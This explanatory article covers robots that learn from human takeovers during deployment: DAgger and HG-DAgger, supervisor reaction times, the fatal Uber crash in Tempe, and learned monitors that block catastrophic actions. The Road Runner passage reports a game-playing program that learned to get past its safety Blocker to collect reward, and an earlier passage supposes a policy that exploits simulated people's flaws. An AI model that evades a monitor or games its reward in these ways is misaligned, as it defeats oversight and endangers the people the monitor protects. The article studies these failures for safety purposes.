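# Robots that learn around people from interventions and corrections

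## What it means for a robot to learn with people present

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine learns its behaviour from data, whereas in older methods an engineer programmed each motion. Developers have mostly trained robots in simulation or in a laboratory before putting them to work. Some now continue the training while the robot works. A person takes over when the robot goes wrong, and developers use the recording of both to train the next version of its controller. During this period, an unfinished controller is moving heavy machinery near people.

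### One session

*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of a robot learning with people present. Two robot arms work side by side to pick up a screwdriver bit and push it into a bit holder. The arms run a policy, a learned function that turns what the robot senses (here, largely images from three cameras) into its next actions. This policy computes fifty actions at a time, or about 1.7 seconds of motion at thirty actions a second.

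An operator watches the robot and takes over with a virtual-reality controller if, for example, the bit is going in crooked. The operator nudges the arm from its current position and hands control back without restarting the attempt. At each handover, the software discards the motions the policy had queued, because they were planned before the correction. When the attempt ends, the operator confirms whether the job got done. Training runs at the same time and produces an updated policy after every five successful attempts, which the arms start using at the next attempt. The training data for this task came to 41 attempts and 21.6 minutes of motion. The operator controlled the robot for 3.69% of that time, or about 48 seconds.

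A rollout is one attempt from start to finish. An intervention is any human act that overrides the running policy, including pressing a stop button. A takeover is an intervention in which the person controls the robot for a while and then hands control back, and the actions recorded during that time are a correction. Gu and colleagues train only on successful rollouts. Their system discards every rollout that failed, timed out or was stopped by a person, and they acknowledge that this may bias the data.

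### Copying and practising

The policy first learned from demonstrations, which are recordings of people driving the arms through the task by remote control. Training a policy to copy demonstrations, with no practice of its own, is called behavioural cloning. Its familiar weakness is that a small error takes the arm somewhere no demonstrator went, where the policy has nothing to copy, and the next error is larger. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) explains that corrections help because they supply human actions for the states the policy reaches. HG-DAgger, a method from 2019, is based on this idea.

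Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large networks that take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot actions. The policy in the bit-insertion session is closely related, but it also predicts the coming video frames. Earlier training on many robots and tasks gives VLAs broad abilities, yet *OopsieRecover* (2026) notes that they can still fail systematically once deployed, for example by colliding with things or dropping them.

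In reinforcement learning, the alternative to copying, the policy practises and each rollout receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained one VLA across 16 two-armed robots, uses about the simplest reward possible, 1 if the attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise. The learner tries to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number usually set a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a success at step 100 is worth about 0.37 at the start, so quicker successes count for more. The value of a situation is the return the policy can expect from there onwards. Finding out which actions lead to higher returns requires exploration, which means trying some actions whose outcomes are not yet known.

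A robot trained to copy its own past rollouts would learn to repeat its mistakes, according to Physical Intelligence, a company that develops vision-language-action models (VLAs). Training also needs a signal that identifies the bad parts, such as an expert's correction or a reward. The company's own training method uses both.

### Why developers train on the real machine

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, without anyone getting hurt. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) credit simulation with fast progress in walking robots and with drones that beat human champions at racing. They also describe how simulators differ from the real world, and several of these differences are directly relevant to robots that handle objects near people.

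Contact is hard to simulate accurately. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a gripped object can suddenly start to slip. Simulators usually reduce all this to contact at single points, or to springs and dampers, because a fuller calculation takes too long. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), careful modelling can often fix a mismatch in the robot's shape or joint limits, but friction and deformation are much harder to get right. Many simulators also simplify sensor noise by adding random noise of a fixed size, whereas the noise in a real depth camera varies with distance and with the surface in front of it.

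Simulated people are mostly simple figures with predefined movements and a few basic reactions to the robot, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit their flaws. For instance, if the simulated person always steps back, the policy could learn to clear a path by driving straight at people. Real installations also often have virtual safety walls that restrict where the arm can go. Simulators often leave these out, so a policy may first encounter them on the real robot. More generally, a failed transfer from simulation can endanger the robot and anyone close to it, according to the survey.

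Simulation is still useful. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a simulator needn't match reality exactly, provided the policy is robust to the differences. But the process they recommend also needs the real robot, because it ends with trying the policy on that robot, adjusting the simulator and retraining.

The other reason for learning on hardware is that deployment brings situations nobody thought to demonstrate. Wang and colleagues list new objects, layouts, user preferences and rare kinds of failure. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a result that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published in September 2026. By the company's own count, its robots failed nearly half of their household trials in 30 homes where they had had no training. They completed 56%, against 9% for a model that lacked the company's dataset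 of human behaviour.

Data from the job itself does seem to help. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), the laundry-robot maker Weave, which uses the company's models, reports that including Weave's data in the model's earlier training halved the number of human interventions per load. Weave is a business partner describing its own product, so the figure deserves some caution. Real practice also takes a lot of human effort. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a VLA that learns from its own trials and from interventions. Among the limitations it lists is that people must still supply the reward labels, the interventions and the resets (returning robot and scene to a starting state), so some of the people around a learning robot are there because the method cannot run without them.

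### Supervisors, participants and bystanders

The supervisor watches the robot and intervenes. This person holds the controls and usually knows best what the policy tends to get wrong, but may have a limited view of the robot's surroundings, particularly when working remotely. eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* describes how a remote specialist takes over for five to ten seconds when Weave's home robot can't handle a garment, then hands back control. The company, quoted in New Atlas, says the specialist gets only the head and wrist cameras and some diagnostic information, with no sound. That is good for the customer's privacy, but presumably the specialist could miss a child coming up behind the robot and would not hear anyone shout.

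Supervisors also have little time to react. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* observes that many policies commit to several actions at once, so a bad motion may be partly over before the operator can tell where it is heading. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical AI* that π0, an earlier VLA, replans every 0.5 or 0.8 seconds, depending on the control rate. Between plans, new camera images do not change the planned actions unless something interrupts them.

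A co-worker or consenting participant knows that the robot is there and, if properly informed, that it is still learning. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), a review of how robots signal their movements, separates collaborators, who share the robot's task, from co-workers, who do their own job next to it. Either can keep a distance, find out where the stop button is, or decline to take part. The owner of a home robot may also belong in this group. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that owners of NEO, a humanoid made by 1X, can schedule sessions in which a company employee operates it remotely, and that 1X hopes to gather training data with the permission of early users. An owner who schedules a session or gives that permission has agreed to take part, but the owner's guests probably haven't.

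That makes the guests bystanders. The 2023 review defines a bystander as someone who has no part in the robot's task but occupies space that overlaps its workspace, and who needs to know how it will move in order to avoid a collision and feel safe. For a robot in training, the definition also has to include consent. A bystander neither supervises the robot nor agreed to take part in its training, and may not know that the policy is unfinished, that anyone is watching through the cameras, or how to stop the robot. Bystanders can move out of the way, but they often approach the robot instead. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot on a city street, people who stopped to interact with it drew in others, including some who had hesitated at first.

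### Failing at the job and hurting someone

A task failure means that the robot does not do the job. A harm event means that it strikes or injures a person. Either can happen without the other. If the screwdriver bit misses the holder and time runs out, the robot has failed without harming anyone. In a hypothetical case of harm without task failure, a robot reaches for a cup where it last saw it, but someone's hand has since moved in. The arm knocks the hand aside, grasps the cup and puts it where it belongs. Gao and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a grasp at an outdated position becomes unsafe when a hand enters the workspace. They define a hazard as a condition that may cause harm, and it exists whether or not the arm hits anyone.

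The usual metrics mostly measure task failure. Under Wang and colleagues' reward, the cup rollout scores 1 unless the person labeling it decides otherwise. Gu and colleagues score their final tests by how many task steps the robot completes, and they treat a rollout that ends in a safety stop the same as one that runs out of time. That is a sensible way to measure whether a bit gets into a holder, but the score cannot show whether the stop had anything to do with a person.

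The word "unsafe" can describe a risk to property as well as to people. In *ALOE* (2026), a person monitors every rollout and intervenes when unsafe behaviour is imminent, and its examples are dropping or damaging the phone that the robot is handling. Such damage may well be the right thing for that supervisor to look out for, but a log that puts it in the same category as harm to people will be of little use for counting injuries.

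### Safety during training and safety afterwards

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) divides the research into safe exploration, which aims to reduce unsafe actions while the robot learns, and safe execution, which concerns how the policy behaves in deployment. Success at one does not guarantee the other. A robot may press far too hard a few hundred times during training before it learns a gentle policy. Training can also pass without incident because a supervisor caught every unsafe action, in which case the policy may still be unsafe when deployed without the supervisor.

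When a robot trains on the job, training and use overlap. In the bit-insertion session, roughly eight updates came out in less than an hour, so a safety test of any one version would have been out of date within minutes. Gao and colleagues say that new weights (the numbers that training adjusts) require validation before release, but the arms in the session loaded theirs at the start of the next attempt, with the operator watching. It isn't clear that updating during the session produced a better final policy. For comparison, Gu and colleagues also collected data with a fixed policy and trained it afterwards. That policy tied on bit insertion and had only one or two fewer successes out of twenty on each of the other three tasks, which they describe as comparable performance. Updating during the session brought improvements sooner, but the policy kept changing while the supervisor was trying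 to learn how it behaved.

A finished policy is also hard to judge from a small number of trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that after 20 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. The same formula gives about 7% after 41 such trials. Those limits may be tolerable for folding towels, but they are far too high for how often a robot hits someone, so evidence about harm has to come from somewhere other than a short run of successful attempts.

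Methods differ in how they treat failed attempts. Gu and colleagues discard them, whereas *ALOE* trains on every rollout, including the failed stretches. Zhang and colleagues report that detailed data on failures and near misses in physical contact are scarce, and they count this among the reasons why safety for VLAs lags behind. Anyone designing a method to train a robot around people therefore has to decide who is protected while the policy explores, what protects them, and which failures somebody has to record.

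## How human takeovers correct a cloned policy

People who are good at a task rarely get into trouble with it, so recordings of them show little about how to get out of it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The policy that copied it often ran up against an obstacle and got stuck. More demonstrations didn't help, because the expert never got into that position.

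Researchers call this weakness of cloning compounding error, because each mistake makes the next one likelier.

### One mistake in a thousand

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the extra cost from a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The policy's expected total cost is then at most the expert's cost plus εT². Roughly, the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps by as much as 1 each.

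If a policy matches the expert 99.9% of the time, then ε = 0.001. Over T = 1,000 steps, about 33 seconds of motion at thirty actions a second, εT² = 1,000, so the bound does not rule out the policy getting every step wrong. That is a worst case, and most tasks turn out better. But Ross and colleagues also cite a constructed problem in which each output becomes the input to the next prediction, and their formula for it gives about 284 expected mistakes in 1,000 steps at the same ε.

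Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in response. It collects expert actions in the states that the policy itself reaches. Under assumptions discussed below, the extra cost is at most uεT, plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. Here ε is the policy's error rate in the states it reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the remaining task if the expert takes every action after it. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, uεT = 1, or about one mistake in the whole run.

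The bound depends on u, which is small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. A person can straighten a screwdriver bit that is going in crooked, but can't restore a smashed glass or undo a blow to someone's head. The linear bound is therefore most useful for mistakes an expert can correct, and is a poor guide to injuries.

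### DAgger, step by step

1. The expert does the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recording.
2. The policy goes onto the robot. Before every action, the software tosses a weighted coin. With probability β the robot executes the expert's action, and otherwise it executes the policy's.
3. For every state the robot visited, the expert supplies a label, meaning the action the expert would take there. This happens regardless of whose action the robot executed.
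4. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and the next policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, usually with a smaller β each time. At the end, the developers keep whichever policy did best in validation.

The method uses a coin toss because early policies are bad. Acting alone, they spend much of their time in states that a better policy would never visit, and labels for those states are mostly wasted. The simplest version omits the coin toss and gives the expert full control in the first round and none afterwards. Ross and colleagues report that this often works best.

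They tested that version on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, with a human player supplying the steering labels. Cloning didn't improve with more laps because most laps looked alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. When the kart fell during training, the game put it back in the middle of the track, an automatic reset that real cars and robot arms don't have.

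### What goes wrong with a person in the loop

Michael Kelly and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Illinois wanted to use this kind of training on a real car. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018), which appeared at a robotics conference the following year, explains why DAgger is a bad fit for human experts.

When β is zero, an unfinished policy has complete control, and the person's steering has no effect on the car. People steer by watching the effect of their last movement, so without that feedback their labels get worse.

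When β is above zero, the person has control some of the time, at random. At ten actions a second and β = 0.5, control would change hands about five times a second on average. To the driver this feels like lag in the steering. Drivers who notice they have lost some control tend to overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when they try to steady an aircraft and make it swing more. Kelly and colleagues point out that switching between two controllers can be unstable even when each is stable by itself. People may also adapt to the lag over time, and the policy then learns to copy the way they compensate for it.

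The coin toss also means the person can't reliably override the policy. Suppose someone steps into the road and the expert brakes hard. With β = 0.5, the car brakes on about half the steps and follows the policy on the rest. A larger β gives the person more control but produces less of the data DAgger is meant to collect, and at β = 1 the method is just cloning. It isn't clear that any value in between is both safe enough and useful enough, and testing this on a physical car would be risky.

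*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives some direct evidence on the quality of labels. Ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster, both by driving the robot and by labelling its rollouts afterwards. After 60 trajectories, policies learned from driving succeeded 60% of the time, against 40% for labelling. The participants seem to have found it hard to say what the robot should have done without seeing the result of their answer. Others had recommended showing the expert slowed-down video of the rollout as an alternative, which removes the coin toss and leaves the policy in sole control while the robot is moving.

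Laskey and colleagues had a second objection that applies even when the expert is perfect. In their simulated grid worlds, DAgger clearly beat plain demonstrations when the policy was a simple linear model, but the advantage disappeared when the policy was flexible enough to represent the expert's behaviour. They also constructed a case in which plain demonstrations lead to the best policy and DAgger may not, because the states reached through earlier mistakes require harder manoeuvres than the task itself. Modern robot policies are very flexible, so in 2016 it was reasonable to ask whether correcting a policy in the states it reaches itself was worth the trouble.

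DAgger-style queries are still used in simulation, where the expert can be software. *DreamVLA* (2026), which trains policies for humanoid robots, starts its software expert from states reached in the learner's failed rollouts and keeps the recoveries that succeed. The software can be queried in awkward positions without burdening a human expert, and no one is near the robot.

### HG-DAgger, line by line

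HG stands for human-gated. A gate is the rule or person that decides, moment by moment, whether the policy or the human controls the robot. In DAgger the gate is a coin flip, whereas in HG-DAgger it is the expert, who takes control when it seems necessary and decides when to hand it back.

Kelly and colleagues write the gate as a function g of the current state x. It equals 0 while x is in the permitted set, the states the expert considers safe, and 1 otherwise. Nobody writes the permitted set down in advance, so it exists only as the expert's judgement from one moment to the next. The action that the car executes at time t in round i is

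πᵢ(xₜ) = g(xₜ) · π_H(xₜ) + (1 − g(xₜ)) · π_N(oₜ)

where π_H is the human expert and π_N is the current policy, which the paper calls the novice. Since g is always 0 or 1, one of the two terms always vanishes and the other party has full control. The human acts on xₜ, the full situation. The policy gets only oₜ, the part of the situation that its sensors and software pass on.

The data from round i are

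Dᵢ = {(oₜ, π_H(xₜ)) : g(xₜ) = 1}

The software stores a label only while the human is driving, and it pairs the human's action with the policy's view of the scene. So if the human swerves because of something the policy can't sense, the data contain a swerve with no visible cause.

The algorithm starts with the demonstrations as its dataset D and an empty log I. In each round the car makes several rollouts, and the software records a label at every time step when the expert has control. If the expert is taking over at that step, the software also writes the policy's current "doubt" to I. At the end of the round, it adds the new labels to D and trains the next policy on all of D. After the last round, it computes a threshold τ from I and returns it with the final policy.

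Doubt comes from using several neural networks as one policy, an arrangement called an ensemble. Each network proposes a steering angle and a speed. Where the training data are plentiful the networks tend to agree, and elsewhere they tend to spread out. The software takes the variance of the proposals for each output and combines them as the length of a vector:

doubt = √(v₁² + v₂²)

If the variances were 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt would be 0.05. Doubt measures how unfamiliar a situation is, but Kelly and colleagues use it as a stand-in for danger. They reason that a policy does badly where it has little data, and that experts tend to avoid dangerous places, so there is little data from them.

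The threshold τ is the mean doubt over the last quarter of the logged takeovers. If the expert had taken over 40 times, τ would be the average doubt at the last ten. Those takeovers come from the most trained policies, which behave most like the finished one. Because τ is an average, some of them must have happened at a doubt below τ, unless all the values were identical. The threshold therefore classifies some states as safe even though the expert thought it necessary to intervene in them.

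During training, τ has no effect on the car, because only the human decides when to switch control. Kelly and colleagues use τ afterwards to judge where the finished policy can be trusted, and suggest it could also trigger a handover to a more cautious controller. A later section covers the problems with letting the robot decide when to switch control.

The training data contain little information about the policy's failures. They include what the expert did after taking over, but not what the policy did just before or why the expert intervened. Near misses that the expert didn't notice aren't recorded at all.

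### Why DAgger's proof doesn't carry over

DAgger's linear bound depends on having an expert label for every state visited in a round, because the proof averages the training loss over all of those states. HG-DAgger has labels only from the takeovers and the original demonstrations. A policy could therefore fit all of those labels and still behave badly in states where the expert didn't take over, without raising the training loss.

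The proof also requires the rollouts to visit roughly the same states the policy would reach by itself. Ross and colleagues show that the two distributions of states differ by at most 2Tβ, where the largest possible difference is 2. For T = 1,000, this bound is useful only when β is below 0.001, meaning the expert acts on fewer than one step in a thousand. DAgger meets this condition by shrinking β on a schedule, whereas in HG-DAgger the expert intervenes as often as the policy seems to need it. The expert also intervenes specifically in bad states, so the rollouts leave out whatever would have happened next. That is desirable when there are people around the robot, but the missing states are also the ones the finished policy will reach when nobody is there to take over.

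Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, describe the same trade-off. Letting the expert decide when to return control gives better expert data, but the data cover states less like those the policy reaches by itself, and long takeovers can move the robot far from those states. To address this, they generate extra training examples around the recorded takeovers, spread according to an estimate of the policy's own errors.

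Kelly and colleagues don't offer a theorem to replace DAgger's guarantee, but that doesn't mean HG-DAgger works badly. DAgger with neural networks doesn't strictly have the guarantee either, because the proof assumes a strongly convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which neural networks don't generally provide. The proof also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to T, whereas practical systems use a handful or a couple of dozen.

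### The driving experiment

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road. The stationary cars were about 30 metres apart, each in a random lane. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 expert labels. Each method then collected five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each, though HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer because the expert rarely had to take over by then.

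In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when β had fallen from 0.85 to about 0.44. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the expert's labels got worse as the steering felt less responsive, but they didn't test this directly.

They also trained policies on a real car and tested each on five obstacle layouts:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
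|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.1173 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.1057 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.0834 |

The last column compares each policy's steering angles with a human driver's, and lower values mean closer agreement. By this measure, HG-DAgger's steering was 21.1% closer to the human driver's than DAgger's was.

The counts are very small. Based on the published rates per metre, the cloning and DAgger policies each drove about a kilometre. If the HG-DAgger policy drove about as far, its zero collisions are compatible with a true rate of up to three per kilometre, at 95% confidence. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance, and say the results suggest that the method deserves further testing on real vehicles. The difference in road departures between cloning and the other two methods is more convincing than any of the differences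 in collisions.

Kelly and colleagues tested the doubt threshold, τ, in simulation by starting the finished policy from states with doubt below τ and from otherwise similar states with doubt above it. Above the threshold, the policy collided about 12 times as often per metre (once every 133 metres, compared with once every 1,650) and left the road about 20 times as often. Departures lasted 3.7 seconds above the threshold and 1.6 seconds below it.

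The threshold separates better states from worse ones, but it's less clear how much of this a simpler rule would have achieved. The starting positions ranged up to 6 metres either side of the median, while the two lanes had a combined width of 6 metres, so about half the range lay off the road. If most of the off-road starts had high doubt, part of the gap between the better and worse states comes from cars that started off the road. A car that hits a parked vehicle every 1,650 metres is also unsafe regardless of its doubt score.

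### Simulated obstacles and real pedestrians

The obstacle cars were simulated in the real-car tests too, so a collision in the table means the car drove through a space where the software had placed a simulated vehicle. The expert could see the simulated road and cars, and drove with an extra steering wheel and set of pedals. Turning the wheel took control from the policy, and pressing a button gave it back. A second person, the safety driver, monitored the vehicle at all times.

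The expert was responsible for producing good labels and the safety driver for preventing accidents, two jobs that later systems often give to one person. An expert who is concentrating on imaginary cars is presumably less likely than the safety driver to notice a real pedestrian.

According to a footnote, gaps in the plotted trajectories mark points where testing had to stop because real pedestrians or other vehicles had entered the test area. People protected bystanders by stopping the car, and the policy played no part. The policy received only seven numbers: the car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the two lane edges, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. The obstacle distances probably referred only to the simulated cars, in which case a person walking into the road would have changed neither these numbers nor the doubt score calculated from them.

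The paper shows these stops as gaps in a line. It also doesn't count them as failures or include them in its results, which is reasonable for a comparison of three training methods. But they were the only moments in the experiment when a stranger could have been hurt.

Kelly and colleagues state the method's main limitation in another footnote. They consider HG-DAgger unsuitable for real-world domains where the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations". This rules out machines that move faster than people can respond, and probably also supervisors who can't see the space around the robot. The next section covers how quickly people respond.

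### From one car to robot arms and VLAs

The case for human gating is stronger for robot arms. Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022), in *BC-Z*, call DAgger notoriously difficult to apply to manipulation, because the expert has to label the right action without being in control. Their system used human gating on a much larger scale than the driving experiment. Seven operators used 12 robots to record 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks, such as putting a bottle in a bowl. The first 11,108 were ordinary demonstrations. For the other 14,769, the current policy attempted the task while an operator stood behind the robot, holding a controller with an override switch. The policy went through 16 rounds of these supervised attempts.

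Jang and colleagues also tested a question that the driving experiment was too small to settle. They kept the total amount of data fixed and trained one policy on ordinary demonstrations only, and another on half demonstrations and half human-gated episodes. Success rose from 27% to 53% on one task, and from 23% to 47% on a set of eight tasks. This is good evidence that corrections in the policy's own states help even with a flexible neural network, contrary to what the grid-world experiments suggested. The two robot results don't really conflict, because people in this study took control of the robot, whereas participants in the 2016 robot study had to label without control. Interventions don't make up for having too little data, however. On four other tasks, single-task policies trained on more than 300 demonstrations, with interventions, never succeeded.

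Operators in BC-Z took over when the robot was about to enter an unsafe state or when they thought it wouldn't complete the task. Jang and colleagues found that interventions per episode fall as the success rate rises, so they could track a policy's progress without running separate tests. The intervention count is a much weaker measure of safety than of competence, because a drop could come entirely from fewer fumbled grasps.

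Developers of VLAs have since adopted the same scheme. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a VLA for folding clothes, uses the same kind of binary gate as the driving paper, and its operator steps in when the robot's state is unsafe, unstable or clearly suboptimal. *PACER* (2026), a paper on taking products apart, lists several more VLA systems that learn from human interventions, including π*0.6. Some of these systems give corrections extra weight in training, which a later section examines.

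*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that stores the last five seconds of the robot's state so that the operator can rewind the robot at takeover. When the operator decides that the policy is about to fail or breach a safety boundary, they choose a moment within those five seconds and the robot returns to it. The correction then starts before the mistake has grown, which is a sensible way to compensate for slow human reactions. But rewinding the robot doesn't restore its surroundings, so a dropped object stays dropped, and a bystander may have moved into the arm's return path.

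The same system phases in the operator's commands to the robot's hand gradually to avoid a jerk. During this short blend, the robot executes a mixture of its last command and the operator's, but the software records only the operator's command as the label. The operator is therefore briefly labeling actions that the robot doesn't quite carry out, which is one of the problems HG-DAgger was designed to remove. The blend is probably too short to do much harm to the training data, but it delays the operator's full control of the hand, which could matter to someone standing next to the robot.

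## Who triggers a takeover, and how reliably

A takeover only helps if it starts in time. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over. In other methods, software monitors the policy and hands control to a person when a score passes a threshold. Either kind of trigger can miss a dangerous moment, raise a false alarm, or respond too late. A miss is more serious than a false alarm because someone can be injured, while a false alarm takes a few seconds of the supervisor's time and adds some unneeded training data.

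How often people get hurt depends on both how often the policy makes dangerous motions and how reliably a takeover is triggered. Suppose a policy makes one dangerous motion per hour and the supervisor misses 2% of them, so one gets through every 50 hours. If training makes the policy ten times safer but the supervisor gets bored and misses 20%, one still gets through every 50 hours.

### How far a robot moves before someone stops it

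In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) timed a person who watched a game-playing program and blocked its worst moves. The person took 0.8 seconds on average to process each observation. Someone supervising a robot would probably take longer, because this person was a researcher watching a simple video game that the team had slowed down for the purpose.

Take a robot moving at 1 m/s, and suppose its supervisor needs those 0.8 seconds to notice a problem and decide to act. Pressing the stop button might take another 0.3 seconds. If the robot then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs half a second and 0.25 metres to stop. The total is

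1 × (0.8 + 0.3) + 0.25 = 1.35 metres.

Many robot arms can reach about a metre, so an arm moving at this speed could cross its whole workspace before the button had any effect.

Remote operation delays both the video reaching the supervisor and the stop command reaching the robot. With an assumed delay of 0.15 seconds each way, the robot travels 1.65 metres. The supervisor also sees the robot 15 centimetres behind its actual position, which makes a close pass harder to judge.

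A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s also covers 2.2 metres in the 1.6 seconds between the first sign of trouble and the robot stopping. To avoid contact, they need to start about 3.6 metres apart with a supervisor on site, and about 4.3 metres apart with a remote one. Most of the 0.3-second figures here are guesses, but halving them wouldn't change the results much.

All of this assumes that the supervisor is watching. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Training also makes the events rarer. In the game Pong, Saunders and colleagues found about one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations at first, and about one in 100,000 after the program had learned to avoid them. At 0.8 seconds per observation, the later rate is about one event in 22 hours of watching.

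### The Tempe crash

In the clearest case of supervision failing to protect a bystander, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. The automated system was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the road was dry and had street lighting.

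The operator wasn't watching the road. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone (NTSB, in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*). Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video. According to NTSB, she had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, so attention can fail even without a long shift.

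The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. Smart Cities Dive reports that it kept changing its classification of her. It never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. *Blind Spot*, a reconstruction of the last seconds, explains that each change also reset the tracking, so the software didn't detect that she was moving into the car's lane.

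The software had recognised the emergency by 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 40 miles per hour and was about 21 metres away. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car could only slow down gradually. Computer control also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. According to *Blind Spot*, the alert to the operator came a second later, which left her about 0.2 seconds and less than four metres. She grabbed the wheel, but the distance was too short to stop the car.

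An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. If the driver reacted in 1.1 seconds, as in the robot example, and braked hard at 7 m/s², a car at that speed would stop in about 43 metres, less than half the distance at which the software first detected her. Uber had made the driver responsible for emergencies without providing a useful warning.

Uber had also cut the number of safety drivers in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune, while General Motors' Cruise affiliate used two. The unit that tested the cars had no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

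The driver's failure rate in such an arrangement depends on the software's, so multiplying the two as if they were independent would misjudge its safety. A driver who has seen the car work without help a thousand times has less reason to watch it the next time. The same applies to a supervisor watching a robot arm that rarely needs help.

### Training software to block the worst actions

If people can't watch forever, software might learn to watch for them. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2017 with three Atari games. While programs learned to play by reinforcement learning, a person checked every action before the game executed it. If an action would have caused a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over the checking permanently.

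The games don't contain real catastrophes, so the researchers defined some. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. They chose events that a last-moment action can prevent. They expected the method to be less useful when such an action would come too late, as when a car is already going too fast for a bend.

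In Pong and Space Invaders, the method prevented every catastrophe and the programs still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even worked on a program that had previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone. Programs that received the penalty but could still carry out the action never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong this was because they forgot what they had learned, and the probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting back up during training, at times to 0.3. A robot policy that keeps training could presumably lose a safe habit in the same way, so a supervisor has to keep watching even after the policy has learned to avoid something.

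Road Runner went less well. Dying at a particular moment let the program replay the easy first level and collect more points, so it had an incentive to get past the Blocker. An early version of the Blocker worked until about 16 million frames into training. Then the program learned to die by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, deaths fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. At 60 frames per second, that is still about one death every three minutes.

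The labour estimate has aged better than the games. The human time needed to train a Blocker is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours. If the program had already been good at avoiding the forbidden zone, with ρ at 100,000, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the program may need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges it could fall off, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

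When a robot trains around people, a good automatic trigger needs examples of danger, but a reasonably safe policy produces very few. The scheme can collect these examples safely because a person blocks each dangerous action before it happens. But this works only if the action can be held until the person decides, as in a slowed-down game.

### Predicting disagreement

In methods based on DAgger, software instead decides when the expert should take over. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to predict whether the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's exceeds a threshold τ. If so, the expert takes over. They set τ at 0.0025, so the policy could be off by up to 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. About a fifth of the initial training examples counted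 as unsafe by this measure.

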